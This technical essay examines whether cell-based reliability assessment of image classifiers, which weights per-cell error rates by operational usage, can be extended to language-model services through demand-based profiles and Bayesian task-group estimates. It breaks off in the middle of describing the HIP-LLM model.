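# Whether cell-based reliability assessment can extend from small classifiers to foundation models

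## How the cell-based method works and how far it has been taken

Cell-based reliability assessment estimates how often a machine-learning classifier will make mistakes in actual use. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of road signs into stop signs, parking signs and one-way signs. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into small regions, or cells, and estimates the classifier's error rate in each. An average of those rates, with more weight on the cells that inputs from users fall into more often, gives the probability that the classifier will get its next input wrong.

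Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at a workshop on AI safety in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, and tested it on points in a square and on two standard collections of small images. Many people now use foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and that can be used for many tasks. Examples include language models and multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A foundation model often has no fixed list of answers to choose from, and people may ask it nearly anything. Whether cell-based assessment can extend to these models depends on how much of the method requires a small classifier with a fixed list of labels.

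### Usage, robustness and the correct label

The weighting comes from software reliability engineering. Software does not wear out, and a fault in a fixed program produces the same failure whenever the same input and internal state recur. The uncertainty is therefore about which inputs trigger a fault and how often those inputs occur. As Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, two people who run the same program can therefore face different chances of failure. Engineers describe how a system is used with an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs or tasks it receives in practice.

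Zhao describes an old study of nine large IBM software products that illustrates how much the profile matters. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

For a classifier, the quantity of interest is the failure probability per demand, which here means the probability of misclassification per input. Write $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ for the operational profile, and let $I(x)$ equal 1 if the classifier mislabels the input $x$ and 0 if it does not. Then

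$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx .$$

A tester who could draw many inputs from the profile and knew the right answer to each could estimate $\lambda$ directly from the fraction of errors, without cells. Cells are used because labelled operational data are scarce and because neural networks have a weakness that a few thousand test images can miss.

That weakness is a lack of robustness. A network may label a picture correctly, then change its answer after a change to the pixels too small to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A robust network gives the same answer throughout a small region around an input. This region is usually a norm ball, the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some radius $\epsilon$.

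Much of the work on verifying neural networks checks whether a ball contains any adversarial example. The cell-based method instead needs the proportion of the ball that the network misclassifies, weighted by how likely each variant is. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, presents this probabilistic notion as more practical. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, the longer journal version of the cell-based work, give two reasons for preferring it. A yes-or-no test doesn't measure how serious the problem is once it has found an adversarial example, and every practical application tolerates some risk. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) also warns that testers are likely to waste their budget on adversarial examples that are unrealistic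 or rarely occur in operation.

Robustness alone is still not reliability. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust and nearly useless. What counts is robustness to the correct label, which the literature calls astuteness. For a region $\eta$ with correct label $y$, the astuteness of a model $M$ is the probability that $M$ predicts $y$ on an input that arrives in that region:

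$$R_M(\eta,y) = \int_{x\in\eta} I\{M(x)=y\}\;\mathrm{Op}(x\mid x\in\eta)\,dx .$$

This is already a small reliability figure, good for one region only. The rest of the method adds many such figures together.

### From cells to one number

Suppose the assessor has cut the input space into $m$ cells that do not overlap and leave no gaps. Let $\mathrm{Op}_i$ be the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and let $\lambda_i = 1 - R_M(c_i,y_i)$ be the probability of error once it has fallen there. Then

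$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

This is the law of total probability, so the only difficulty is obtaining the two lists of numbers on the right.

The assessor first chooses cells small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label, because otherwise there is no single $y_i$ to test against. Here Zhao and colleagues rely on r-separation, the property that inputs with different correct labels lie at least $2r$ apart. Earlier work on real image collections gives this some support, finding values of $r$ three to seven times larger than the radii that robustness researchers commonly use. To estimate $r$, the assessor finds the closest pair of differently labelled points in the available data, then makes the cells smaller than the distance between them. More data can reduce this minimum distance but never increase it, so the estimate of $r$ may be too high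 and the cells too large. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend that operators keep monitoring $r$ and divide the cells again if it shrinks much.

The assessor next estimates the usage weights by kernel density estimation. This places a smooth curve, such as a bell curve, over every observed data point and adds the curves up, so the sum is higher where points are closer together. The width of the curves, called the bandwidth, determines how far each observation's influence spreads. For a small cell, multiplying the estimated density at the centre by the cell's volume gives the weight $\mathrm{Op}_i$. The assessor measures the uncertainty in this weight by resampling the data many times and refitting the density each time. This step needs no labels, so it takes comparatively little work.

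Each cell then needs a correct label, and cells come in three sorts:

- A normal cell contains labelled data points, all with the same label, and takes that label.
- An empty cell contains no data. The assessor draws random inputs inside it, lets the classifier label them, and takes the majority answer as correct.
- A cross-boundary cell contains data points with different labels, so the estimate of $r$ was too large there. Zhao and colleagues conservatively set its error rate to 1.

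The rule for empty cells is circular, because it takes the correct label from a vote among the predictions of the classifier under assessment. The rule works if the classifier is right more often than wrong in the cell. If the classifier is wrong throughout the cell, the vote returns the wrong label and the method records zero errors. Most cells in any realistic image space will always be empty, since few arrangements of pixels are plausible pictures of anything.

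Once the cell has a label, the assessor samples inputs inside it and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. Plain random sampling is enough for an easy problem. For a robust model, errors are rare, and observing an event with probability one in a million takes on the order of a million draws. Multilevel splitting needs fewer draws because it breaks the rare event into a sequence of more likely events, each conditional on the one before. Six events with probability one in ten, for example, give a combined probability of one in a million.

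Finally the assessor combines the means and the variances. If all the estimates are independent of one another, the mean of $\lambda$ is the sum of the products of means, and its variance is

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda]=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]+\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\Big).$$

A normal approximation turns this into an upper confidence bound, the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations for a bound at 97.5%.

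Dong and colleagues offer a simpler way to think of the procedure. Ordinary testing checks a classifier on its test images. Cell-based assessment adds many extra test cases around each image, gives them all that image's label, and weights each group in proportion to how often such images occur.

### Points in a square

The running example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set for people who assess AI dependability. The data are points in a unit square, each in one of two classes, which can be thought of as red and green traffic lights. The task is to train a classifier and then bound the probability that it mislabels the next point.

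Zhao and colleagues estimated $r$ at 0.004013 and chose square cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells. A computer can visit all of them, at about 0.04 seconds each. The estimated failure probability was 0.004891, or about one error in 204 inputs. The same classifier's error rate on the test set was 0.0180, or about one in 56. They applied the same procedure to two more synthetic sets, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

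| | Siemens example | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Estimated r | 0.004013 | 0.004392 | 0.002001 |
| Cells | 250 × 250 | 250 × 250 | 500 × 500 |
| Average cell error, unweighted | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Estimated failure probability λ | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |

In the Siemens column, the error rate would be 0.002982 if every cell counted equally. The usage weights raise it by almost two thirds, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, and that boundary runs through the most heavily used part of the square. Where use is nearly even, as in the sparse set, the weighted and unweighted figures are almost the same.

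The gap between $\lambda$ and the test error is harder to accept. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, so the two should agree up to sampling noise. In the sparse set they differ almost tenfold. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of these classifiers and treat the new estimate as a sensible middle point, but the voting rule for empty cells is probably part of the reason. The rule counts errors in an empty cell only where the classifier's predictions within that cell differ, so it can miss whole regions where the classifier is consistently wrong. In the table, the gap is widest where data are sparse and narrows to a factor of 1.5 where they are dense, which fits this explanation.

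The confidence bounds also need careful reading, because the column headed "variance" very likely holds standard deviations. For the Siemens example, that column lists 0.000004 beside a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. A variance of 0.000004 would put the bound at about 0.0088, and the printed bound follows from the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The same is true of the other two synthetic sets, and the journal version reprints the rows unchanged. With 62,500 cells of roughly equal weight, a variance of 0.000004 would also require every cell's error rate to be as uncertain as a single coin toss.

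On that reading, the margin of error is very narrow, and the test error of 0.0180 lies far outside it. The margin is narrow because the errors in thousands of cells are assumed to be independent and so cancel out. But the bumps in the usage estimate had a bandwidth of 0.2, or fifty cells, so one data point shifts the estimated usage of thousands of neighbouring cells together. A badly chosen bandwidth shifts the estimates for all the cells, and errors shared in this way do not cancel out. The bound covers sampling noise within the model but not the chance that the model is wrong.

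### Images, and why compression helps with only half the problem

A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Even splitting the range of each number in half produces $2^{3072}$ cells, or roughly $10^{925}$, which is too many to visit. The usage estimate also fails, because kernel density estimation in thousands of dimensions would need far more data than anyone has.

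To estimate usage, Zhao and colleagues trained a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The space of these lists, called the latent space, had 8 dimensions for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation is workable at that size, and it makes sense there because an image's features decide how common it is and its exact pixel values hardly matter.

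Compressing images into a latent space does not reduce the number of cells that must be checked. Compression discards fine pixel detail, which is what adversarial examples exploit. Each point in the latent space decodes to one clean picture, but a huge number of pixel variants share that picture's features and correct label, and the classifier might get any of them wrong. Because the classifier takes pixels as input, an assessor who wants to know its error rate must still test in pixel space.

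Zhao and colleagues assessed only the most-used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 cell took 6.74 seconds to assess, so one machine assessing all 23,000 in turn would need about 43 hours. The estimated failure probability for CIFAR-10 was 0.234, compared with a test error of 0.085.

This time the estimate is well above the test error, which suggests that the neighbourhoods of the images held many mistakes that testing on the clean images did not reveal. It is unclear how much of the excess a user would notice, because the sampling treats all pixel variants in a neighbourhood as equally likely, while real cameras and lighting vary in more particular ways. However good the ranking by usage, errors in cells below the cut-off also go uncounted, and these cells could together make up a good share of use even if each is rare. The figures date from 2021 and concern networks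 that are tiny by present standards (the CIFAR-10 classifier in the journal version had about 15 million parameters), but they still show how quickly the work required grows when the inputs go from two dimensions to a thumbnail photograph.

### Six assumptions

The original method depends on six assumptions. The table groups them by what they require of the application: inputs that vary continuously, so that distances and volumes are meaningful; a fixed set of labels; or an operational profile that does not change between assessment and use.

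| Assumption | Step | Continuous inputs | Fixed labels | Stable profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with different labels lie at least 2r apart, and the data suffice to estimate r | Choosing the cell size | needed | needed | – |
| All inputs in a cell smaller than r have one correct label | Labelling cells | needed | needed | – |
| The available data are a fair sample of the operational profile | Estimating usage | – | – | needed |
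| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | Labelling empty cells | – | needed | – |
| Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Sampling errors | needed | – | needed within each cell |
| All estimates of usage and error are independent | Combining the estimates | – | – | – |

Text already fits the first column poorly, because a prompt has no pixels to change slightly and there are too many possible prompts to count. Free-form answers are a problem for the second, because somebody has to decide what a failure is before anyone can count failures. The independence assumption is the only one that doesn't depend on the kind of input, the kind of output or whether use stays constant. Dong and colleagues concede that it is "hard to justify in practice" even for classifiers, but they keep it because it makes the arithmetic tractable and because other reliability models that divide up the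 input space also use it.

Some of the others have partial remedies. Developers usually collect similar amounts of training data for each class, but classes seldom occur equally often in use, so an assessor may have to reweight the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products. People can label the empty cells where a vote seems risky, though this adds expense. If there is evidence of how inputs vary within a cell, the assessor can replace the even spread with a better distribution. Each remedy requires knowledge of the application, which is easier to get for an underwater camera than for a general-purpose assistant.

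### What the journal version added

The longer paper, in print since May 2023, gave up the shortcut of taking only the most-used cells. Dong and colleagues build one norm ball around each image that they have, draw $k$ of these balls at random, and compute a weighted average

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{w_1\hat\lambda_1+\dots+w_k\hat\lambda_k}{w_1+\dots+w_k},$$

in which $w_i$ is the estimated usage of ball $i$ and $\hat\lambda_i$ its estimated error rate. Random sampling lets the assessor put a figure on the uncertainty that comes from looking at only a few balls. It also needs a seventh assumption: that this uncertainty swamps any error in the usage and robustness estimates themselves.

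The paper does not resolve a problem with the weighting. If the images are already a fair sample of use, common kinds of image are already common among the balls, and multiplying by estimated usage counts their frequency twice. On MNIST, the weights change the error estimate greatly. For the normally trained network, the unweighted average error is above the test error of 0.0235, while the weighted estimate is 0.000474, about a fiftieth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven profile. They may be right, but an estimate that changes this much with weighting depends at least as much on the density estimate in an eight-dimensional latent space as on the classifier.

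They also estimated $r$ in pixel space (0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and added adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the estimated failure probability from 0.3152 to 0.0968 but raised the test error from 0.0854 to 0.1628, so the two measures rank the networks in opposite order. The cell-based ranking is plausible if pixel noise of that strength is common in use. The value 0.0968 is less plausible because it is below the same network's test error. It is probably this low because many of the sampled images came from the training set, where the network errs on only 0.13% of images.

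The remaining experiments applied the method outside the benchmark datasets. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The assessors compressed each 256 × 256 colour image from its camera to eight numbers. When estimating $r$, they excluded images that showed more than one object because these have no single correct label. In another experiment, a wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and the assessment suggested that in this case the training could reduce reliability overall.

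The most reassuring check used the simplest model, a decision tree with eleven inputs and three possible outputs. The tree is part of CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals judge how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Dong and colleagues compared the cell-based estimate with a plain simulation of 100,000 samples, and the two agreed. The simulation was feasible because the tree has so few inputs. It is not feasible for images, so the estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no independent figure to check them against.

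Much of the paper covers how an engineer can use $\lambda$. If the classifier mislabels a pipe, the vehicle may steer too close to it. Dong and colleagues trace such chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into accidents. They use it to work back from a tolerable accident risk to a tolerable error rate for the classifier. They also supply templates for a safety case, the structured argument that regulators in some industries require. The templates turn each modelling assumption into a claim that the builder must defend for the specific application.

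One half of the method, the step that produces $\lambda_i$, now appears in a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025). The assessor estimates the probability of a local robustness violation, by rare-event sampling or multilevel splitting, and compares it with a critical value fixed beforehand. The draft's clause on such methods has no counterpart to $\mathrm{Op}_i$, so an assessor who follows it learns how the network behaves around chosen inputs, but not how often it will fail in service.

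The published applications cover only classifiers and object detectors. In November 2026 Zhao applied the method's vocabulary, including operational profiles, failure probabilities and local robustness, to language-model services, but presented this as a research agenda and described validating the whole as an open task.

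## First view: keep the structure and replace cells with user demands

Zhao, who led the original paper, makes the most developed case for extending the method. Zhao argues that a language model is still software, so the assessor still has to estimate how likely the service is to do what its users require, given how they will use it. Profiles, failure probabilities and confidence bounds keep their meaning. The modelling gets harder because the assessor has to decide what counts as one use, what counts as a failure and which differences between inputs matter. Zhao adopts the definition in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), where reliability is the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from the operational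 profile.

### From cells to demands

In the original method, the assessor estimated the frequency of each cell and measured errors over the small variations within it. Text has no distance comparable to that between pixels, so Zhao separates the cell's two roles.

The assessor now estimates how often each modelled demand occurs. A demand is the smallest unit of use that the assessment distinguishes, and depending on the service it may be a specified question or a whole conversation about a disputed bill. Users can express the same demand in many ways. The realisation distribution $K_u(x\mid d)$ describes how often a user population $u$ expresses demand $d$ as the concrete input $x$, with its particular wording, format and context. Local probabilistic robustness is then the probability that the model meets the requirement on an input drawn from this distribution.

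Zhao illustrates the need for this with a calculator that gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25" because its programmers wrote a rule to ignore spaces. Nobody can write such a rule into a language model for every pair of equivalent requests. In *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy when the testers altered individual words in its prompts. So an assessor who has tested one wording of a request can't assume that the model fails equally often on the others.

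| What the assessor needs | Image classifier | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of use | Cell | Modelled demand |
| How often each unit occurs | Cell weight, from a density estimate | Demand frequency $P_u(d)$, from records of use |
| The variations within a unit | Norm ball around an image | Wordings, formats and contexts that leave the task unchanged |
| How often each variation occurs | Evenly spread, by assumption | Frequencies observed among users, $K_u(x\mid d)$ |
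| The standard for a correct output | Label | Stated requirement |
| Grounds for treating a unit as one | r-separation | An argument, case by case, that the acceptable answers stay the same |

Replacing cells with user demands removes several of the original assumptions. Frequencies replace volumes, so inputs need not vary continuously. The assessor states the requirement in advance, so there is no circular vote in empty cells. The assessor can also keep the number of units manageable by choosing a resolution that the records support.

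Defining demands narrowly leaves few observations of each, while defining them broadly pushes most of the variation into the realisation distribution, which is harder to observe. r-separation also has no real substitute, because adding "not" or changing one digit in a written request can change the right answer.

### Two layers of weights

Zhao describes the calculation in words. Written out, the failure probability per demand for the population $u$ is

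$$\lambda_u=\sum_d P_u(d)\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,\Pr(\text{failure on }x).$$

The inner sum is the failure rate of one demand across all the ways that users express it. The outer sum averages those rates, weighted by how often each demand occurs. The last factor would be 0 or 1 for a fixed classifier. Here it is a probability because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

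The algebra is otherwise the same as in the cell method. Zhao and colleagues listed the true distribution of inputs inside a cell as an unsolved problem, and the language version also has it.

Zhao's running example is a customer-support assistant. It reads an account summary and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions and can recommend handing the case to a person, but it cannot change an account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its users bring three kinds of dispute.

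| Dispute | Share of use | Failure rate across users' wordings | Contribution | Failure rate on one standard wording | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fee | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Duplicate charge | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Charge after cancellation | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.9% | | 0.5% |

The assistant fails on 1.9% of disputes, and the rarest kind accounts for more than half of the failures. An assessor who tested only the standard wordings would report 0.5%, just over a quarter of the true rate. Repeating the same tests would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

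The 10% in the third row is itself an average. Suppose that three quarters of the people who dispute a charge after cancellation write a clear message, on which the assistant fails 5% of the time, and the other quarter write a muddled one, on which it fails 25% of the time. The average failure rate is then 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%. The shares of clear and muddled messages form a small realisation distribution, and calculating the average requires these shares as well as the two failure rates. Zhao makes the same point about published experiments on prompt wording, which show that failure rates vary within a demand but not how often users choose the wordings that fail more often.

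### Finding out how people phrase their requests

According to Zhao, the assessor must establish that each variation in wording preserves the user's demand and how often that variation occurs. Having a language model write a thousand paraphrases in minutes is therefore not enough. The evidence could come from users' edits to their own messages, from alternative wordings in past records, or from studies in which people phrase a request themselves.

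Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, give a good reason to make this effort. They compared real and generated queries to the question-answering service of the Danish national encyclopedia. Only 21% of 1,000 real queries were well-formed sentences, and the median length was 5.5 words. GPT-5.2 wrote the generated queries from the encyclopedia's articles, with real queries in its prompt as examples of style, but its queries averaged 21.5 words. When an older model rewrote them as natural questions, 97.5% were well formed.

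The difference affects any judgement of the service, which declines to answer when its search finds no relevant article. A language model can help the search by first drafting a hypothetical answer to look for. This raised the share of queries with sources by 32.9 percentage points on generated queries that a model had shortened to keywords, and by 14.2 points on real queries.

Hussain and Nielbo state the contrast more strongly. They say the generated queries implied that over 90% of queries needed a language model's help, while only 27.8% of real ones did. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The search found sources for 93–95% of generated queries with such help, so it must have succeeded without help on about 60% of the keyword ones. The smaller contrast is still large enough to mislead an assessor. But it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the model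 took its topics from the articles while users chose their own, so the demands also differed.

The assessment can still include deliberately difficult wordings because, as Zhao notes, a tester can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards. In the example above, testing 500 clear and 500 muddled messages about cancelled accounts would give a raw failure rate of 15%. Weighting the clear results by 0.75 and the muddled ones by 0.25 would bring it back to 10%. This correction doesn't cover kinds of message that nobody tested.

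### Counting variation once, and recognising the same demand

The realisation distribution is easy to misuse. If an assessor draws test messages straight from a fair record of use, they already come in users' own wordings and in the right proportions. In the billing example, 10,000 such messages would produce about 190 failures, and the resulting 1.9% would be complete. Raising it because the model is known to be sensitive to wording would count the same failures twice. In symbols, the profile over concrete inputs is

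$$P_u(x)=\sum_d P_u(d)\,K_u(x\mid d),$$

and weighting failures by $P_u(x)$ gives $\lambda_u$ directly. Zhao accordingly treats local robustness as part of the usage model and warns against adding it as an independent risk. The assessor needs to model it separately when the profile lists demands without their wordings, or when real messages are too scarce to test directly. The usage weights that Dong and colleagues gave to their images carry a similar risk.

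All of this assumes that the assessor can tell when two messages express the same demand. The assessor could compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts receive similar lists. Distance between embeddings would then replace distance between pixels. Zhao rejects embedding distance as sufficient evidence that two demands are the same. Some caches save money by returning a stored result when a new prompt resembles an old one, and experience with them supports Zhao's objection.

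*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested an existing cache, which matched prompts by similarity, on requests that varied in details such as an item's name and price. The cache returned a wrong answer every time it found a match. Every match was bound to be wrong because the test contained no repeated requests, and the cache would have done better on ordinary traffic. But the test isolates the case that should worry an assessor, in which two nearly identical messages require different responses.

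*KGCache* (2026) reports a milder result for a cache that stores facts retrieved for earlier questions. In one of two question collections, the stored facts only partly overlapped with those a fresh search would have fetched, at every similarity threshold that produced any matches. With strict thresholds, the final answers still scored within 1.2 percentage points of those produced without a cache. Similarity can therefore suggest which messages to group, if somebody then checks whether the same answers are acceptable for them. It can also miss true matches, since a customer who writes "refund?" and one who writes a three-paragraph complaint may want the same thing.

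### When nobody knows the frequencies

Records will often be too sparse to establish how common each wording is. Zhao suggests considering a set of plausible distributions and using the least favourable. Suppose the assessor of the billing assistant knows only that between 10% and 40% of messages about cancelled accounts are muddled. The worst case is 40%, which gives a failure probability of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13% for cancelled-account messages and raises the overall failure probability from 1.9% to 2.2%.

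Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a paper that Zhao co-wrote, develop the idea for image classifiers. Ordinary probabilistic robustness requires one fixed distribution of perturbations, such as evenly spread noise. The non-parametric version takes the lowest value over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions:

$$R_{\mathrm{NP}}(x,y)=\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\omega}\{h(x+\varepsilon)=y\}.$$

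Here $h$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\varepsilon$ a perturbation drawn from the distribution $\omega$. The value cannot exceed ordinary robustness under any distribution in the set. It cannot fall below worst-case robustness, which is zero if any permitted perturbation causes an error. If the set contains every possible distribution, it includes one that always picks the same adversarial example, and the measure then equals worst-case robustness. The choice of set therefore needs at least as much justification as the choice of a single distribution would.

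Wang and colleagues search for the least favourable distribution by combining several bell-shaped distributions of noise. A small network sets their positions, widths and weights for each image, and training adjusts the network so that the noise makes the classifier err as often as possible. The noise may not change any pixel by more than a fixed amount. They then draw perturbations from the combined distribution and count how often the classifier still gives the right label.

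The experiments covered four network designs and three collections of small photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 16/255 of its range, a network called ResNet18 mislabeled CIFAR-10 images in 23.7% of trials under the learned distribution of changes, 3–5% under three fixed kinds of noise, and about 97% or more under deliberate attacks. With a limit of 4/255, the failure rate under the learned distribution was only 3.2%, so the result depends heavily on how much change the assessor allows. All these percentages exclude images that the network misclassified before any change, which a reliability estimate would have to include.

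The estimates are also less conservative than the definition because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a search restricted to their mixtures can miss the worst distribution. In their results, the search lowered ResNet18 to 64.9% when the noise could depend only on an image's label, but only to 76.3% when the noise could depend on both the label and the image. The second search should have been able to lower it at least as far, since it had more options.

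A cautious value also does not account for variation outside the chosen set. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets, ResNet18 scored 53.2% on the new measure, but motion blur at the lowest severity level reduced its accuracy to 33.8% of normal. Blur probably changes some pixels by more than the limit allows.

None of the experiments involves a language model. The search adjusts noise smoothly, which is possible with pixel values but not directly with words. Wang and colleagues could define the permitted set by limiting the change in each pixel, but an assessor of a language model would have to define it by meaning. As the billing example illustrates, the principle of taking the worst plausible distribution carries over easily to text, but the procedure for finding that distribution is harder to transfer.

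### From an estimate to a decision

Zhao describes what a complete reliability claim might look like for the customer-support assistant. The company accepts a particular version of the service for a particular population of customers only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%.

A conversation starts with a new dispute. It ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a person or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a preset length limit. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details and telling the customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't. Experts check some of the cases, and rules or a model judge the rest. The assessor uses the expert checks to correct for errors in the other judgments.

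Suppose the tests give an estimated failure probability of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is under the 2.5% limit but the bound is over it, so the evidence does not support acceptance, though it also does not prove that the true probability exceeds the limit. These numbers are hypothetical, and Zhao does not recommend 2.5% as a limit for real services.

If conversations were independent and the judgements free of error, about 12 failures in 670 conversations would yield roughly this estimate and bound. At the same failure rate, the company would need just over 1,400 conversations to bring the bound under 2.5%. The choice of wordings can also reverse the decision. With 670 conversations, the earlier example's true failure rate of 1.9% would probably put the bound above the limit, while its 0.5% rate on standard wordings would put the bound well below it.

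Real conversations are rarely independent, because they may share a customer, a billing incident or a retrieved document. If 1,400 conversations came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same group, the usual statistical correction would divide their number by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, making them equivalent to about 778 independent ones.

Outcomes can also depend on one another within a session. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) begins to address this with a model in which each session has a hidden condition. This condition tends to persist from one task to the next and changes the chance of success, so failures can cluster. Experiments with Anthropic and OpenAI models on four datasets suggest that treating tasks as independent can make reliability estimates overconfident. The experiments used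 sessions assembled from benchmark questions, so how much failures cluster in real conversations remains to be measured.

Zhao wants the upper bound to cover all of this, together with uncertainty about the profile, the realisation distribution and the judge. More test conversations reduce only some of that uncertainty. For example, they would not correct a profile that describes the wrong customers. The decision also holds only for the version assessed, so the record should include a review date and list the changes that require a new assessment.

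### What Zhao leaves open

Nobody has yet validated the whole scheme, though published studies support individual parts of it in the settings they examined. Researchers still need to test whether models of demands and wordings predict failures in later use, and whether the confidence intervals contain the true failure rate as often as they should.

Some services may never have good enough records. Several models may fit the same observations if user groups are small, privacy rules restrict the data, or the judges share a bias. Zhao would then have the assessor report a cautious bound or state that the evidence does not support the claim. A low failure probability also would not establish that a service is secure, because attackers choose inputs to defeat it and need not follow the operational profile.

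Zhao also leaves full AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, for later work. For an agent, one demand might be a complete mission. The profile would have to cover the state of the environment, the available tools and the agent's permissions. An unacceptable action along the way would count as a failure even if the final answer were right.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried a small part of this in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, using a system that looks up official hazard statements for chemicals. They had three models read the same web pages and combined their answers by majority vote. Voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. The test covered only nine substances and used a usage profile that the researchers declared rather than measured. They also gave the models saved copies of the pages, so the test did not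 cover errors that one agent passes to the next.

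## Second view: keep usage weights and test task groups directly

Zhao's scheme measures how often each demand occurs and how often the model fails across the wordings of that demand. A simpler approach drops the second measurement. The assessor sorts use into task groups, such as Python coding or reading comprehension, runs the model on a sample of tasks from each group, and weights the failure rates by use. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of use and the model fails on a fraction $\lambda_g$ of its tasks, then

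$$\lambda=\sum_g w_g\,\lambda_g .$$

This method uses the cell formula with much larger cells and no perturbed inputs. As with messages drawn from a fair record of use, a fair sample of tasks needs no separate robustness test. The tasks in a group must appear in the sample in the same mix as in use, but they need not share a correct answer or be equally hard. The method therefore doesn't need r-separation or the vote in empty cells, but its estimate depends entirely on whether the sample is fair.

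Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have developed this approach furthest, in a method called HIP-LLM. Zhao is a co-author, so the first two views reflect different choices about how much detail to model more than a disagreement between opposing groups.

### Updating beliefs about a coin

HIP-LLM is a Bayesian method. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over success rates, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 flips. Suppose the prior is Beta(2, 2), which carries about as much weight as having already seen two heads and two tails. Adding the observed counts gives Beta(5, 9). Its mean is 5/14, or about 0.36, between the observed 0.30 and the prior's 0.50.

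An assessor may have no good reason to start with two of each. Imprecise probability is an approach that keeps a whole set of priors and updates every one of them. If the prior counts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can each lie anywhere from 1 to 3, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{3+\alpha}{10+\alpha+\beta},$$

which ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which is narrower than its stated priors imply.) After 300 heads in 1,000 flips, the same priors would give a range of only 0.300 to 0.302. The width of the range shows how much of the conclusion still rests on the choice of prior.

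The coin example also shows how to predict a run of successes. Under Beta(5, 9), the chance that the next two flips are both heads is (5 × 6)/(14 × 15), or 0.143. Squaring the mean gives 0.128, which is too low because the coin's true rate of heads is unknown, and possible rates above the mean raise the chance of a run more than those below it reduce it.

### From the coin to a language model

For task group $j$ in domain $i$, the tester runs $N_{ij}$ tasks and counts $C_{ij}$ successes. The model treats each task as a flip of a coin with success rate $\theta_{ij}$:

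$$C_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N_{ij},\theta_{ij}),\qquad \theta_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu_i\nu_i,\,(1-\mu_i)\nu_i\big).$$

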